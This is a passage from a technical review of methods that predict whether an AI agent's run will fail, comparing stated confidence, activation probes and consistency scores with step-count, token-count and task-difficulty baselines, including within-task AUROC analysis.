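This baseline always gives a failed run a safer score than a successful run of the same task, by $1/(k-1)$, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0 on every mixed task. More runs make the gap smaller but don't change the order. A score that contains no information about the run, with a within-task AUROC of 0.50, would seem to beat this baseline easily, so the proper reference is 0.50.

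The problem also arises outside agent research. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) studied models trained on all examples but one and tested on the one left out. Leaving out a failure lowers the failure rate of the training data, and leaving out a success raises it. On random data, where AUROC should be 0.50, logistic regression averaged 0.23 because its predictions stayed close to the average of the training data.

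Austin and colleagues correct this by removing one more training example, with the opposite outcome to the one left out. In the three-run example, run A's history then loses its failure and run C's loses one of its successes. Each run's history now contains one success, so all three tie and AUROC is 0.50.

An operator could use only earlier runs, but that doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose a task has one failed run and one successful run, and the first run gets the benchmark's average failure rate as its uncertainty. The second run then gets 100% if the first failed and 0% if it succeeded, so the failed run has the lower uncertainty in either order.

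Leave-one-out rates can also distort a predictor that combines past success with evidence from the run. *CatBoost* (2017), which introduces a machine-learning method for data with many categories, shows that a model can sometimes recover an example's own outcome from the average outcome of the others. In the three-run example, a model that recognised the task could learn that 0% means failure and 50% means success. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues combined the two kinds of information on LiveClawBench but report no within-task AUROC for the combination, because leave-one-out rates make it impossible to interpret.

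## Do uncertainty estimators beat step count, token count and task category?

An agent's own confidence predicts failure better than a step count for some tasks and models but not others. Lin and colleagues compared the two in four experiments, two on HotpotQA questions with a six-step budget and two on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks with a 50-step budget. At every step, the agent stated how likely it was to succeed in the end and how confident it was in its current action. The researchers multiplied the action confidences so far to get a second score, the prefix product.

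### Stated confidence against step count

Both scores competed with the step-count baseline, which uses only the number of the current step and the budget. In three of the experiments, the AUROCs over all checkpoints were:

| Task and model | Mean steps per run | Stated probability of success | Prefix product | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 3.2 | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
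| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 33.5 | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the stated probability and the step count had similar AUROCs. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.112, which barely excludes zero. Lin and colleagues made twelve comparisons on these runs, and this difference was not significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes many comparisons. The stated probability had a slightly worse Brier score than the step count (0.251 against 0.228), but that difference was not significant after the correction either. The prefix product's lead in AUROC remained significant after the correction.

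Lin and colleagues then gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took only 2.7 steps on average. Length varied so little that step count had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. The stated probability and the prefix product both ranked checkpoints better, and the differences remained significant after the correction. But both were worse than the baseline as probability estimates, with calibration errors more than 0.2 higher and Brier scores about 0.05 worse. Gemini's confidence therefore contains some information about success, but this experiment is a weak test of whether a score adds information beyond length, because length predicted nothing.

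The long ALFWorld runs reversed the result. For both models, the stated probability was worse than the step count on AUROC, Brier score and calibration error, and all six differences remained significant after the correction. The prefix product's AUROC was about the same as the step count's for Qwen and lower for Llama. Run length may partly explain why the product did better than the stated probability, because the product can only stay level or fall as a run continues. If an agent reported 95% confidence in every action, the product would rank checkpoints exactly as the step count does.

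Correcting the stated probabilities with isotonic regression did not make them useful for distinguishing successes from failures. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two forecasts, so when Llama's higher probabilities went with lower success rates, it gave practically every checkpoint the same forecast. The corrected forecast was almost perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC was 0.498, about chance level.

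Step count leads on ALFWorld partly because successful runs stop early, and partly because task types differ in both run length and success rate. On the easiest type, Qwen's runs averaged 16.3 steps and 96.7% succeeded, while on the hardest type they averaged 46.1 steps and 13.5% succeeded.

These figures suggest that task type would be a strong baseline, although Lin and colleagues did not include it. In a test set with equal numbers of runs from the easiest and hardest types, a forecast made before the first step from task type alone would have an AUROC of 0.92.

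### Comparing runs at the same step

At any fixed step, the step count has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so its whole advantage comes from pairs of checkpoints at different steps.

For HotpotQA, we can count these pairs from the number of runs that reached each step and their success rates. In about 26% of the pairs, the failed and successful runs are at the same step, so they tie. In the other 74%, the failed run's checkpoint is the later one 59% of the time. This gives an AUROC of 0.566, close to the fitted baseline's 0.562.

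On ALFWorld, failed runs supply many checkpoints at late steps that few successful runs reach. Llama succeeded in 31.7% of runs, but only 11.0% of its checkpoints came from successful runs. Given the overall mean of 38.3 steps per run, these rates imply that successful runs averaged about 13 steps and failed runs about 50, which is the whole step budget.

This difference in length is enough to produce a high AUROC. Suppose that every successful run takes $T_S$ steps and every failed run takes $T_F$, with $T_F$ larger. A share $1-T_S/T_F$ of the failed checkpoints comes after the last successful one, and the step count ranks all of those correctly. The remaining failed checkpoints cover the same steps as the successful ones, so the step count gets half credit for them:

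$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{T_S}{T_F}+\frac12\cdot\frac{T_S}{T_F}=1-\frac{T_S}{2T_F}.$$

With 13 and 50 steps, this is 0.87. The measured value of 0.768 is lower because some successful runs were also long and supplied late checkpoints. Giving every run the same total weight would not change the 0.87, since the failed runs' checkpoints would still come later on average.

The same mechanism may explain why Llama's stated probability did worse than chance. The probabilities it stated rose during the runs, while the runs still going became less likely to succeed. An invented example with two runs shows what this can do to AUROC:

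| | Steps 1–10 | Steps 11–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful run states | 65% | (finished) |
| Failed run states | 55% | 85% |

At every step the two runs share, the failed run has the lower confidence, so AUROC at each of those steps is 1. Over all checkpoints, AUROC is 0.20, because 40 of the failed run's 50 checkpoints have higher confidence than any checkpoint in the successful run. Llama's 0.293 shows that one confidence threshold for all steps would work badly. It doesn't show whether Llama's confidence ranks runs correctly at a given step, such as step 10.

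Step count is still useful for monitoring a single run. An ALFWorld run still going at step 45 will probably fail, and an operator can act on that. But if twenty runs have all reached step 45, step count can't help the operator choose between them. Comparing runs at the same step would test whether the agent's confidence can, since an AUROC above 0.5 would show that confidence contains information that step count lacks. Some of that information could still be about task difficulty.

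Hathidara comes closer to such a test. He trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent by rewarding it when the probability it stated at a step was close to the eventual outcome of the run. He then compared its confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output. The last column gives the AUROC of the trained confidence after removing the part that these two variables can predict:

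| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and output length | Trained confidence, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The length baseline beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Even there, the trained confidence stayed well above chance after adjusting for length, whereas the same adjustment left the untrained confidence between 0.479 and 0.534. A score can therefore do worse than a length baseline and still contain information that length does not. The data have one recorded run per game, so that information may reflect which games are hard.

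In a second experiment, Hathidara trained agents as they acted in ALFWorld. He evaluated them over all steps, at the first step alone and over the first three steps, where the step number has almost no predictive value. Over those three steps, four versions of the reward raised pooled AUROC by 0.048 to 0.101. A control agent, rewarded for the format of its confidence statements but not for their accuracy, gained 0.019, with an interval that included zero. Late checkpoints from long failed runs can't have produced these improvements. At the first step, however, every attempt at a task starts from the same observation, so any gain there must come mainly from ranking the tasks.

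### Token count against a model's activations

Comparing runs at the same step removes the step count's advantage but not the token count's, because those runs can still have used different numbers of tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared a baseline that used three numbers derived from the tokens and turns so far with a probe of the internal state of the coding model Laguna-XS.2. The probe was a logistic regression that predicted failure after a given turn from the 2,048 numbers that represent the latest token in one layer of the model.

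The baseline had the higher pooled AUROC at every turn they tested:

| Turn | Baseline's lead over the best probe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.029 |

Between runs of the same task, the baseline's AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503, probably because it was largely measuring the length of the bug report. At a fixed turn, all runs have the same number of turns, so the baseline must be ranking them by token count. After one turn, those tokens come from the instructions and the bug report, which are the same in every attempt at a task, and from the agent's first message.

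Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could predict trajectory length from the activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ up to 0.98), so the probe did not lose because it lacked information about length. They could also tell which code repository a run came from. With 2,048 inputs and at most 500 tasks, the probe may have fitted chance patterns that a model with only three inputs could not. The software itself worked, since AUROC was 1 when they added a feature that contained the outcome and close to 0.5 when they used random noise.

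A probe that beats chance in pooled AUROC may therefore be detecting length or the repository. Any estimator built on activations carries this risk, since activations can contain information about both, even if the estimator's designers didn't intend to use it.

### Task category and past results

On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested how much the current run adds when an operator already knows how often the same model failed the task in its other runs:

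| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Current run | 0.726 | 0.211 |
| Failure rate of the other runs | 0.894 | 0.103 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 |

Adding the run improved the ranking by 0.029 but left the Brier score unchanged to three decimal places. The task's history already contained most of what the run predictor could contribute. A new task has no history, so the run predictor should instead be compared with the task's difficulty tier and domain, which also outperformed it.

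### Estimators that authors tested against length or difficulty

The clearest published success against a length baseline comes from measuring how abstract an agent's reasoning is. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin split the written reasoning into chunks and ask a language model to compare them in pairs. A statistical ranking model turns these comparisons into a score for each chunk, ranging from broad plans to fine details. A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicts failure from the shape of the curve these scores form over the run.

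Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt each problem in a set of olympiad-style science questions five times. On average, 58.2% of attempts succeeded. Using a classifier to discard doubtful attempts raised this to 68.0%, achieving 39.5% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given. The classifier was more accurate than a length-only baseline at every level of coverage. The comparison with perfect selection suggests that the classifier was choosing between attempts at the same problem, in which case problem difficulty can't explain the improvement.

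The classifier also predicted SWE-agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89. On other collections of SWE-agent runs, final length alone had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.66, while task difficulty, measured by the failure rate of a task's other runs, had an AUROC of 0.945. If those figures carry over, the classifier's AUROC is far higher than length alone would give, but task difficulty could explain it.

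In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin report negative results for the method on the multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond and on reasoning written by Qwen3-30B. They conclude that the signal depends on both the model and the problem.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tests whether an agent is more likely to be wrong on tasks where its repeated runs take different paths. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, using tools to search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where the ten runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions, and 41–65% where they followed four or more. This gap remained after controls for task difficulty. Consistency detected failures with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78.

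Controlling for difficulty does not necessarily remove the effect of length. If two runs choose the same action with a probability of 0.9 at each step, they follow identical paths 73% of the time over three steps but only 35% of the time over ten. Questions that need more steps would therefore produce more distinct paths even if the agent were equally sure of each action. The problem could be larger on SWE-bench, where average run length differed about eightfold between models in the paper's results. Comparing consistent and inconsistent tasks with similar run lengths would show how much length matters.

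Consistency is still practical when an operator can do a few extra runs. Answering only when three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy on 54–62% of the questions, 6 to 14 percentage points higher than answering every question from a single run.

*SELFDOUBT* (2026) looks for signs of doubt within a single piece of reasoning. Its main measure compares how often a model hedges with how often it checks its work. To build word lists for hedging and checking, the method prompts several language models for terms that express uncertainty or verification, keeps the terms most of them agree on, and expands both lists using examples of the tested model's own reasoning.

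Across seven models and three sets of reasoning questions, *SELFDOUBT* found that 96% of answers were correct when the reasoning contained no hedging. On the remaining answers, the full score significantly outperformed semantic entropy while using a tenth of the compute. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The paper describes trace length, the amount of reasoning a model writes, as inconsistent across models.

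A ratio of hedging to checking need not grow with length, because if both double when the reasoning doubles, the ratio stays the same. The rule about reasoning without any hedges does depend on length. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing a hedge, 82% of 20-sentence traces would contain none, but only 13% of 200-sentence traces would. The rule may therefore partly select short reasoning about easy questions. The experiments also used questions answered in one piece, so they don't establish how the score would perform on agent runs.

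### Comparisons between estimators

Most evaluations focus more on comparing uncertainty methods with each other than with length or difficulty. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) adapted single-answer methods to whole agent runs. They tested five models on tool-use tasks from BFCL-v4 and on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. Each model made one graded attempt at every task, plus three more used to measure consistency.

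The methods fall into families, and Bouchard and Chauhan report the AUROC of the best method in each family, averaged over models and datasets:

| Family | Mean AUROC of the best method | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.628 | None |
| The agent's assessment of its own run | 0.691 | One model call |
| Consistency of final messages | 0.603 | Three further runs |
| Consistency of actions | 0.705 | Three further runs |
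| Consistency of outcomes, judged by another model | 0.686 | Three further runs and three judgements |

These averages are optimistic because they use whichever method turned out best for each model and dataset. An operator would have to choose a method in advance, and a bad choice can perform much worse. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, one token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over all steps and 0.228 when taken from the first step alone.

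For τ²-Bench, Bouchard and Chauhan also report two trivial baselines, the number of agent turns and the number of tool calls, but they report none for BFCL. They make paired comparisons between consistency and the agent's self-assessment, but not between consistency and these counts.

The consistency scores offer an indirect check on length. One compares which kinds of action the runs used, ignoring order and frequency. Another counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, so it responds to differences in length. For MiniMax-M3 on telecom tasks, the first had an AUROC of 0.85 and the second 0.61, so variation in length between repeated runs doesn't explain the first score's success. But each task has only one graded run, so these AUROCs only compare runs from different tasks, and task difficulty could account for much of the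 result.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicts success from the activations of coding agents. One of its two methods measures how much the model's internal state changes between reasoning, acting and receiving feedback. The other averages the internal states at the ends of the agent's actions, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. The paper excludes the final submit command so that the predictor can't learn from its wording.

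The tests covered three models on command-line, database and Python tasks, with at most ten turns. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the two methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score. The better method's AUROC was 0.029 to 0.139 higher than that of Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which predicts success from token probabilities and the structure of the run.

Mammen and colleagues report no baseline based only on length, step count or task category. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which the new methods beat, is a partial substitute because step count is one of its features. Mammen and colleagues did not compare the new methods with a predictor that had access to difficulty. Each model attempted each task once, and code repositories could be identified very well from the activations that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined. A baseline built from the task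 text would show how much of the improvement comes from recognising the task.

### Confidence at the last step

The highest AUROCs for stated confidence come from web research. Li and colleagues ran five models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. They calculated AUROC separately for each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and averaged the results, so differences in scores between models or benchmarks couldn't raise the average.

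Confidence stated at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the runs, none of the signals exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Taking the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to agents changing direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It stated confidences of 70% and 65% for two early searches, abandoned that approach, and reached 95% only after finding the right person. The two early confidences were for searches that had no bearing on the final answer.

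The wording of the question is unlikely to be the main cause, though it may also have contributed. In the main experiments, the agent rated how likely its next tool call was to return useful information, rather than its own chance of answering correctly. Li and colleagues tried two other versions that asked about the final answer. With one of the models, on two benchmarks, both showed the same weak start and late rise.

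The study has no length or step-count baseline and would benefit from one at both points. The final step count is a fair baseline at the end of a run. In Fan and colleagues' web-research runs, failed runs were nearly twice as long as successful ones, so step count might predict failure reasonably well. The 0.85 should be compared with the step count's score rather than with 0.5.

A score measured at the halfway point, or at any other fraction of a run's realized length, can depend on the final length. This affects a promising result from Li and colleagues, who used GLM-5.1 to look for repeated unsuccessful searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. At the halfway point, this predicted failure better than stated confidence did (0.680 against 0.560). But longer runs give the agent more steps before the halfway point in which to repeat a search, so some of this advantage may come from the final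 length.

Li and colleagues did check for task difficulty. They divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups according to how many of the eight runs succeeded, and measured AUROC around the agent's last change of direction:

| Difficulty | Success rate | AUROC one step before the last change | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4.8% | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| Medium | 50.3% | 0.539 | 0.821 |
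| Easy | 90.9% | 0.567 | 0.766 |

Confidence became more informative in every group, so differences in difficulty between groups can't explain the rise. An operator couldn't use this directly, because nobody knows during a run whether the latest change of direction will be the last.

The late rise is less pronounced in command-line work. For three models on TerminalBench, stated confidence already had an AUROC between 0.655 and 0.781 halfway through the run. Li and colleagues suggest that commands change files and settings, so an agent can't abandon an approach as easily as it can abandon a web search.

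### Which studies report trivial baselines

The table compares the methods in this section with length or difficulty. A positive margin means the method had the higher AUROC.

| Method | Benchmark | Trivial baseline | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability (Lin and colleagues) | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Step count | +0.029, did not survive correction |
| Stated probability (Lin and colleagues) | ALFWorld | Step count | −0.222 and −0.475 |
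| Prefix product (Lin and colleagues) | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Step count | +0.068 |
| Prefix product (Lin and colleagues) | ALFWorld | Step count | −0.023 and −0.106 |
| Trained confidence (Hathidara) | ALFWorld, TextWorld, WebShop | Step number and output length | −0.106, −0.133, +0.051 |
| Activation probe (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | SWE-bench tasks | Tokens and turns | −0.029 to −0.093 |
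| Abstraction curves (Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin) | Olympiad-style science questions | Length | More accurate at every level of coverage |
| Consistency of paths (*When Agents Disagree With Themselves*) | HotpotQA | Controls for difficulty | Accuracy gap remains |
| Hedging and checking (*SELFDOUBT*) | Reasoning questions, no agent | Trace length | Length inconsistent across models |
| Adapted single-answer methods (Bouchard and Chauhan) | τ²-Bench | Turns and tool calls | No paired comparison |
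| Adapted single-answer methods (Bouchard and Chauhan) | BFCL-v4 | **None** | – |
| Activations (Mammen and colleagues) | Command-line, database and Python tasks | **None** | – |
| Last-step confidence (Li and colleagues) | Web research and expert questions | **None** | – |

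## Can a score tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task?

Most of the evaluations described so far have only one graded run per task, so a score may do well because it tracks task difficulty. To test whether a score contains information about the run itself, researchers can have the same model attempt a task several times and compare scores only among those attempts.

### The repeated-run design

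Every comparison is between runs of the same task by the same model, so neither the task nor the model can explain why one run gets a higher score than another. These comparisons give the within-task AUROC, which can be computed only on mixed tasks, meaning those with both failing and successful runs.

A score with no information about the run has a within-task AUROC of 0.50 on average, but chance can push it above or below that. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measure the effect of chance with a permutation test. They keep every run's score, shuffle the outcomes among the runs of each task and recalculate the AUROC, repeating this many times. Each task keeps its number of failures, so the shuffled results show the AUROC a score would get if it reflected only the task's difficulty. The agent failed django-10914 once in ten runs, so in a tenth of the shuffles the failed run would have the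 highest score and the AUROC on that task would be perfect by chance.

The shuffled results vary less when there are more tasks. If task $u$ has $P_u$ failed and $N_u$ successful runs, their standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_u P_uN_u(P_u+N_u+1)/12}}{\sum_u P_uN_u}.$$

This is 0.19 for one task with five failures and five successes, and 0.019 for 100 such tasks.

### Early in the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the first few turns of each run and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data. The results on the two largest collections differ sharply:

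| Collection | Turns observed | Within-task AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2 | 0.517 | 0.644 |
| SWE-agent | 5 | 0.543 | 0.686 |
| SWE-agent | 10 | 0.599 | 0.722 |
| SWE-agent | 20 | 0.653 | 0.746 |
| SWE-rebench | 2 to 20 | 0.494–0.501 | 0.660–0.672 |

On SWE-rebench, the predictor ranked runs of different tasks moderately well but couldn't rank runs of the same task, even after twenty turns. It did better than chance on only 46–48% of the mixed tasks. The choice of features doesn't seem to explain the contrast with SWE-agent, because using the eight SWE-rebench features on the SWE-agent runs changed within-task AUROC by at most 0.035.

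Published monitors performed close to chance at the start of a run. Automata had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn. Fourteen versions of EarlyEval scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step on SWE-rebench, and between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps. At the end of the run, EarlyEval's within-task AUROC was still below 0.58, while its pooled AUROC reached 0.77.

The models' internal activations were hardly more informative. Probes on the first ten turns averaged 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. One Qwen probe reached 0.551 and remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

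### Later steps and weaker models

The loss of short runs doesn't explain the rise on SWE-agent. Among the runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth.

The signal appears later and is weaker on other data. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs from four combinations of model and agent framework. One of the four is the SWE-rebench collection, so the results partly overlap with those above. The main predictor used features of the bug report and counts of what the agent had done so far, such as files inspected, errors, edits and tests. After 20,000 tokens, its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.50 in all four settings, which is about chance level. By then, the agent had executed a test in 88% of the SWE-rebench runs and edited code in 33%, so the agents had done more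 than read the bug report.

On SWE-rebench, AUROC rose to 0.52 after 30,000 tokens, 0.54 after 40,000 and 0.56 after 60,000, but only 23% of runs got that far. Srinivasan and colleagues also scored finished runs by whether the agent had edited the same places as the reference solution, counting how many of them it had changed. Even this measure, which requires the correct solution, had a within-task AUROC of only 0.62.

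Failures also seem to be harder to predict for stronger models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC of predictors on its runs (p = 0.004). AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. On SWE-agent, AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

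The figures for individual models are imprecise. LiveClawBench has 500 mixed combinations of model and task, an average of about 29 per model, with about three runs each. If every model had about 29, chance alone would give each model's AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.08. An AUROC of 0.444 is therefore compatible with a score that carries no information, but 0.832 is not. The mixed tasks also differ between models, since a weak model may always fail a task that a strong model sometimes solves. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the pattern as an association because the models differ in more than capability. It is still a reason not to assume that results from older Llama agents apply to current agents.

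### What a near-chance result rules out

A run may contain a signal even when the AUROC is close to 0.50. For the Laguna probes, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 mixed tasks and a standard error of 0.0193. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a signal when the true AUROC differs from 0.50 by 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%), which is 0.054 here. The test would probably have missed a true AUROC of 0.53, but values of 0.554 or more are hard to reconcile with the data.

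An equivalence test checks whether the AUROC is close to 0.50. Srinivasan and colleagues applied one to a model trained only on comparisons between runs of the same task. On 38,447 pairs from 1,737 mixed SWE-rebench tasks, the 90% interval for its AUROC was 0.49 to 0.51, inside the range of 0.47 to 0.53 that they counted as equivalent to chance. They can rule out all but a very small average signal for this type of predictor after 20,000 tokens. A predictor that used the content of the agent's edits could still do better.

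The average might also hide a signal on easy tasks, where failures could come from avoidable early mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by success rate. On tasks the agent solved more than 75% of the time, AUROC was still 0.50.

### Testing what a score adds

One way to test whether the current run adds information beyond the task's history is to predict failure from the history alone, from the run alone and from both together. In the LiveClawBench comparison from the previous section, adding the run to the history raised pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923.

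This gain may come from a better estimate of task difficulty rather than from recognising bad runs. The history consists of only about two other runs, so it measures difficulty imprecisely, and the current run can improve the estimate. For instance, if the agent meets a large and confusing code base, that is evidence about every attempt at the task. The predictor based on the run alone had a within-task AUROC of 0.587, so it contained some information about which runs of a task fail. But it is unclear how much of that information the combined predictor uses, because its leave-one-out history makes a within-task AUROC meaningless.

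Conditional logistic regression avoids having to estimate difficulty at all. It assumes that the log-odds of failure for run $i$ of task $u$ are $\alpha_u+\beta^\top x_i$, where $\alpha_u$ is the task's difficulty for this model and $x_i$ describes the run. If $P_u$ of the task's runs failed, the probability that they were the runs in the set $F_u$ is

$$P(F_u\mid P_u)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{i\in F_u}\beta^\top x_i\big)}{\sum_{A:\,|A|=P_u}\exp\big(\sum_{i\in A}\beta^\top x_i\big)},$$

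where $A$ runs over every set of $P_u$ runs that could have failed. All these sets are the same size, so $\alpha_u$ appears equally often in each term and cancels.

Suppose one of three runs failed, and their uncertainty scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta=5$, the run that scored 0.8 has a 67% probability of being the failure. With $\beta=0$, each run has a probability of one third. Fitting the model means finding the $\beta$ that makes the observed failures most probable across all mixed tasks.

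The description $x_i$ can include the number of steps or tokens so far as well as the uncertainty score. The score's coefficient then measures how much the score helps predict the outcome beyond length, with the task and model fixed. This controls for both trajectory length and task difficulty.

Researchers can also use the method to train a predictor without rewarding it for learning task difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got a small improvement on SWE-agent this way, with within-task AUROCs of 0.526, 0.535 and 0.547 after one, three and five turns. In the three settings that Srinivasan and colleagues added to SWE-rebench, the conditional models scored between 0.48 and 0.51 after 20,000 tokens. Training on pooled data is therefore not the main reason early predictors do badly within tasks.

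### Same task, different models

Comparing different models' runs of the same task controls for the task but not for the model. When Shi and Assunção made such comparisons, model identity alone predicted failure better (0.72) than the predictors based on the run itself (0.60 to 0.61).

Shi and Assunção split the pairs by which model had failed to find out what their predictors had learned. In most pairs, the model with the lower overall success rate failed, but in some the stronger model did. A predictor that uses information about the run should have an AUROC above 0.50 in both groups.

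| Score | AUROC when the weaker model failed | AUROC when the stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Length and model identity | 0.756 | 0.373 |
| Predictor, last eight steps | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Predictor, all steps so far | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The predictors did worse than chance when the stronger model failed. They never received the model's name, but they had apparently learned to recognise signs of a generally weak model. In a conditional logistic regression that held the task fixed, adding the all-steps predictor to model identity changed the AUROC by −0.011 (interval −0.024 to 0.002). When Shi and Assunção added the predictor's score to both task difficulty and model identity, the change in pooled AUROC was equivalent to zero in all 18 versions they tried.

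These data can't give a strict within-task AUROC because no model attempted a task twice. Shi and Assunção therefore also used a collection in which two Llama models had each attempted 522 tasks at least four times. Differences between tasks accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs by the same model on the same task accounted for 42%. Models often fail tasks that they can solve, so there are many bad runs to detect. But the outcome of a run may not be predictable early on. If it depends on a choice at step 30, there may be nothing unusual to detect at step 5.

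### Repeated attempts at reasoning problems

Reasoning problems without tools are easier to repeat, so researchers can collect many more attempts per problem. Bulut used a public set of 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. He trained a probe on the model's activations over the first four tokens of its answer, closely following a published experiment that reported an AUROC of 0.84.

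The pooled AUROC was 0.849. Bulut then applied the same probe within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, and its AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527). This within-problem AUROC remained indistinguishable from chance at all ten points he tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token, which suggests that the probe had relied on traces of the question that faded as the model wrote its answer.

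In a later check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training the probe, so that it couldn't use differences between problems. This gave a small signal, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Probes trained separately for each problem reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 on three of the 22 problems after only four tokens. These three problems contain just 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect an average weighted by failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning first.

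Bulut also used a different set of problems for a test planned in advance. He added fifteen measures of the model's behaviour over its first 512 tokens to a baseline that used only the question and the model's identity. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167. With only 33 attempts, the test found no reliable gain but couldn't rule out a moderate one.

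Other models and measures give similar results. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 attempts per question from four open models and trained probes on the activations about 15% of the way through. The averages over the four models were:

| Benchmark | AUROC across questions | AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.68 | 0.55 |
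| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BBH (logical deduction) | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Zhou and colleagues found a slightly larger drop, from a higher starting point, for the logit gap, which measures how far the model's preferred token leads the next candidate. The logit gap ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly when the two attempts were at different questions and 58.3% when they were at the same question. It is computed from the attempt's own tokens, so it retains some information about the attempt, but much less than the pooled AUROC of 0.799 suggests.

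He and colleagues then trained scorers only on pairs of attempts at the same question, matched by how far each attempt had progressed. With $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the activations of a successful and a failed attempt, and $s$ for the score, each pair contributes

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(h^+)-s(h^-))}}$$

to the training loss. This is conditional logistic regression for one success and one failure. The scorer for the last phase of the reasoning had a within-question AUROC between 0.61 and 0.94, depending on the model and benchmark. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B it reached 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a probe trained in the usual way.

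Most of this signal comes late in the attempt. AUROC generally rose from phase to phase, and the last phase ends just before the answer. In one of the twelve comparisons, a probe on the activations immediately before the answer beat the new scorer (0.83 against 0.77). The phases also depend on the attempt's final length, so the method is better suited to choosing among finished attempts than to warning about unfinished ones. When He and colleagues used it to pick one of 32 attempts at each GSM8K problem, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 84.6% for the usual probe.

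### Length within a single task

Comparing runs of the same task by the same model controls for difficulty but not length. Two attempts can differ in how quickly the model commits to an answer, and a score may detect only this difference. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that reads the first 48 tokens of an answer. In 237 pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 71% of the time. Its accuracy was 76% in the 185 pairs where the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier, but only 52% in the other 52 pairs. A simple classifier based on the words in those 48 tokens did slightly better overall, at 76%.

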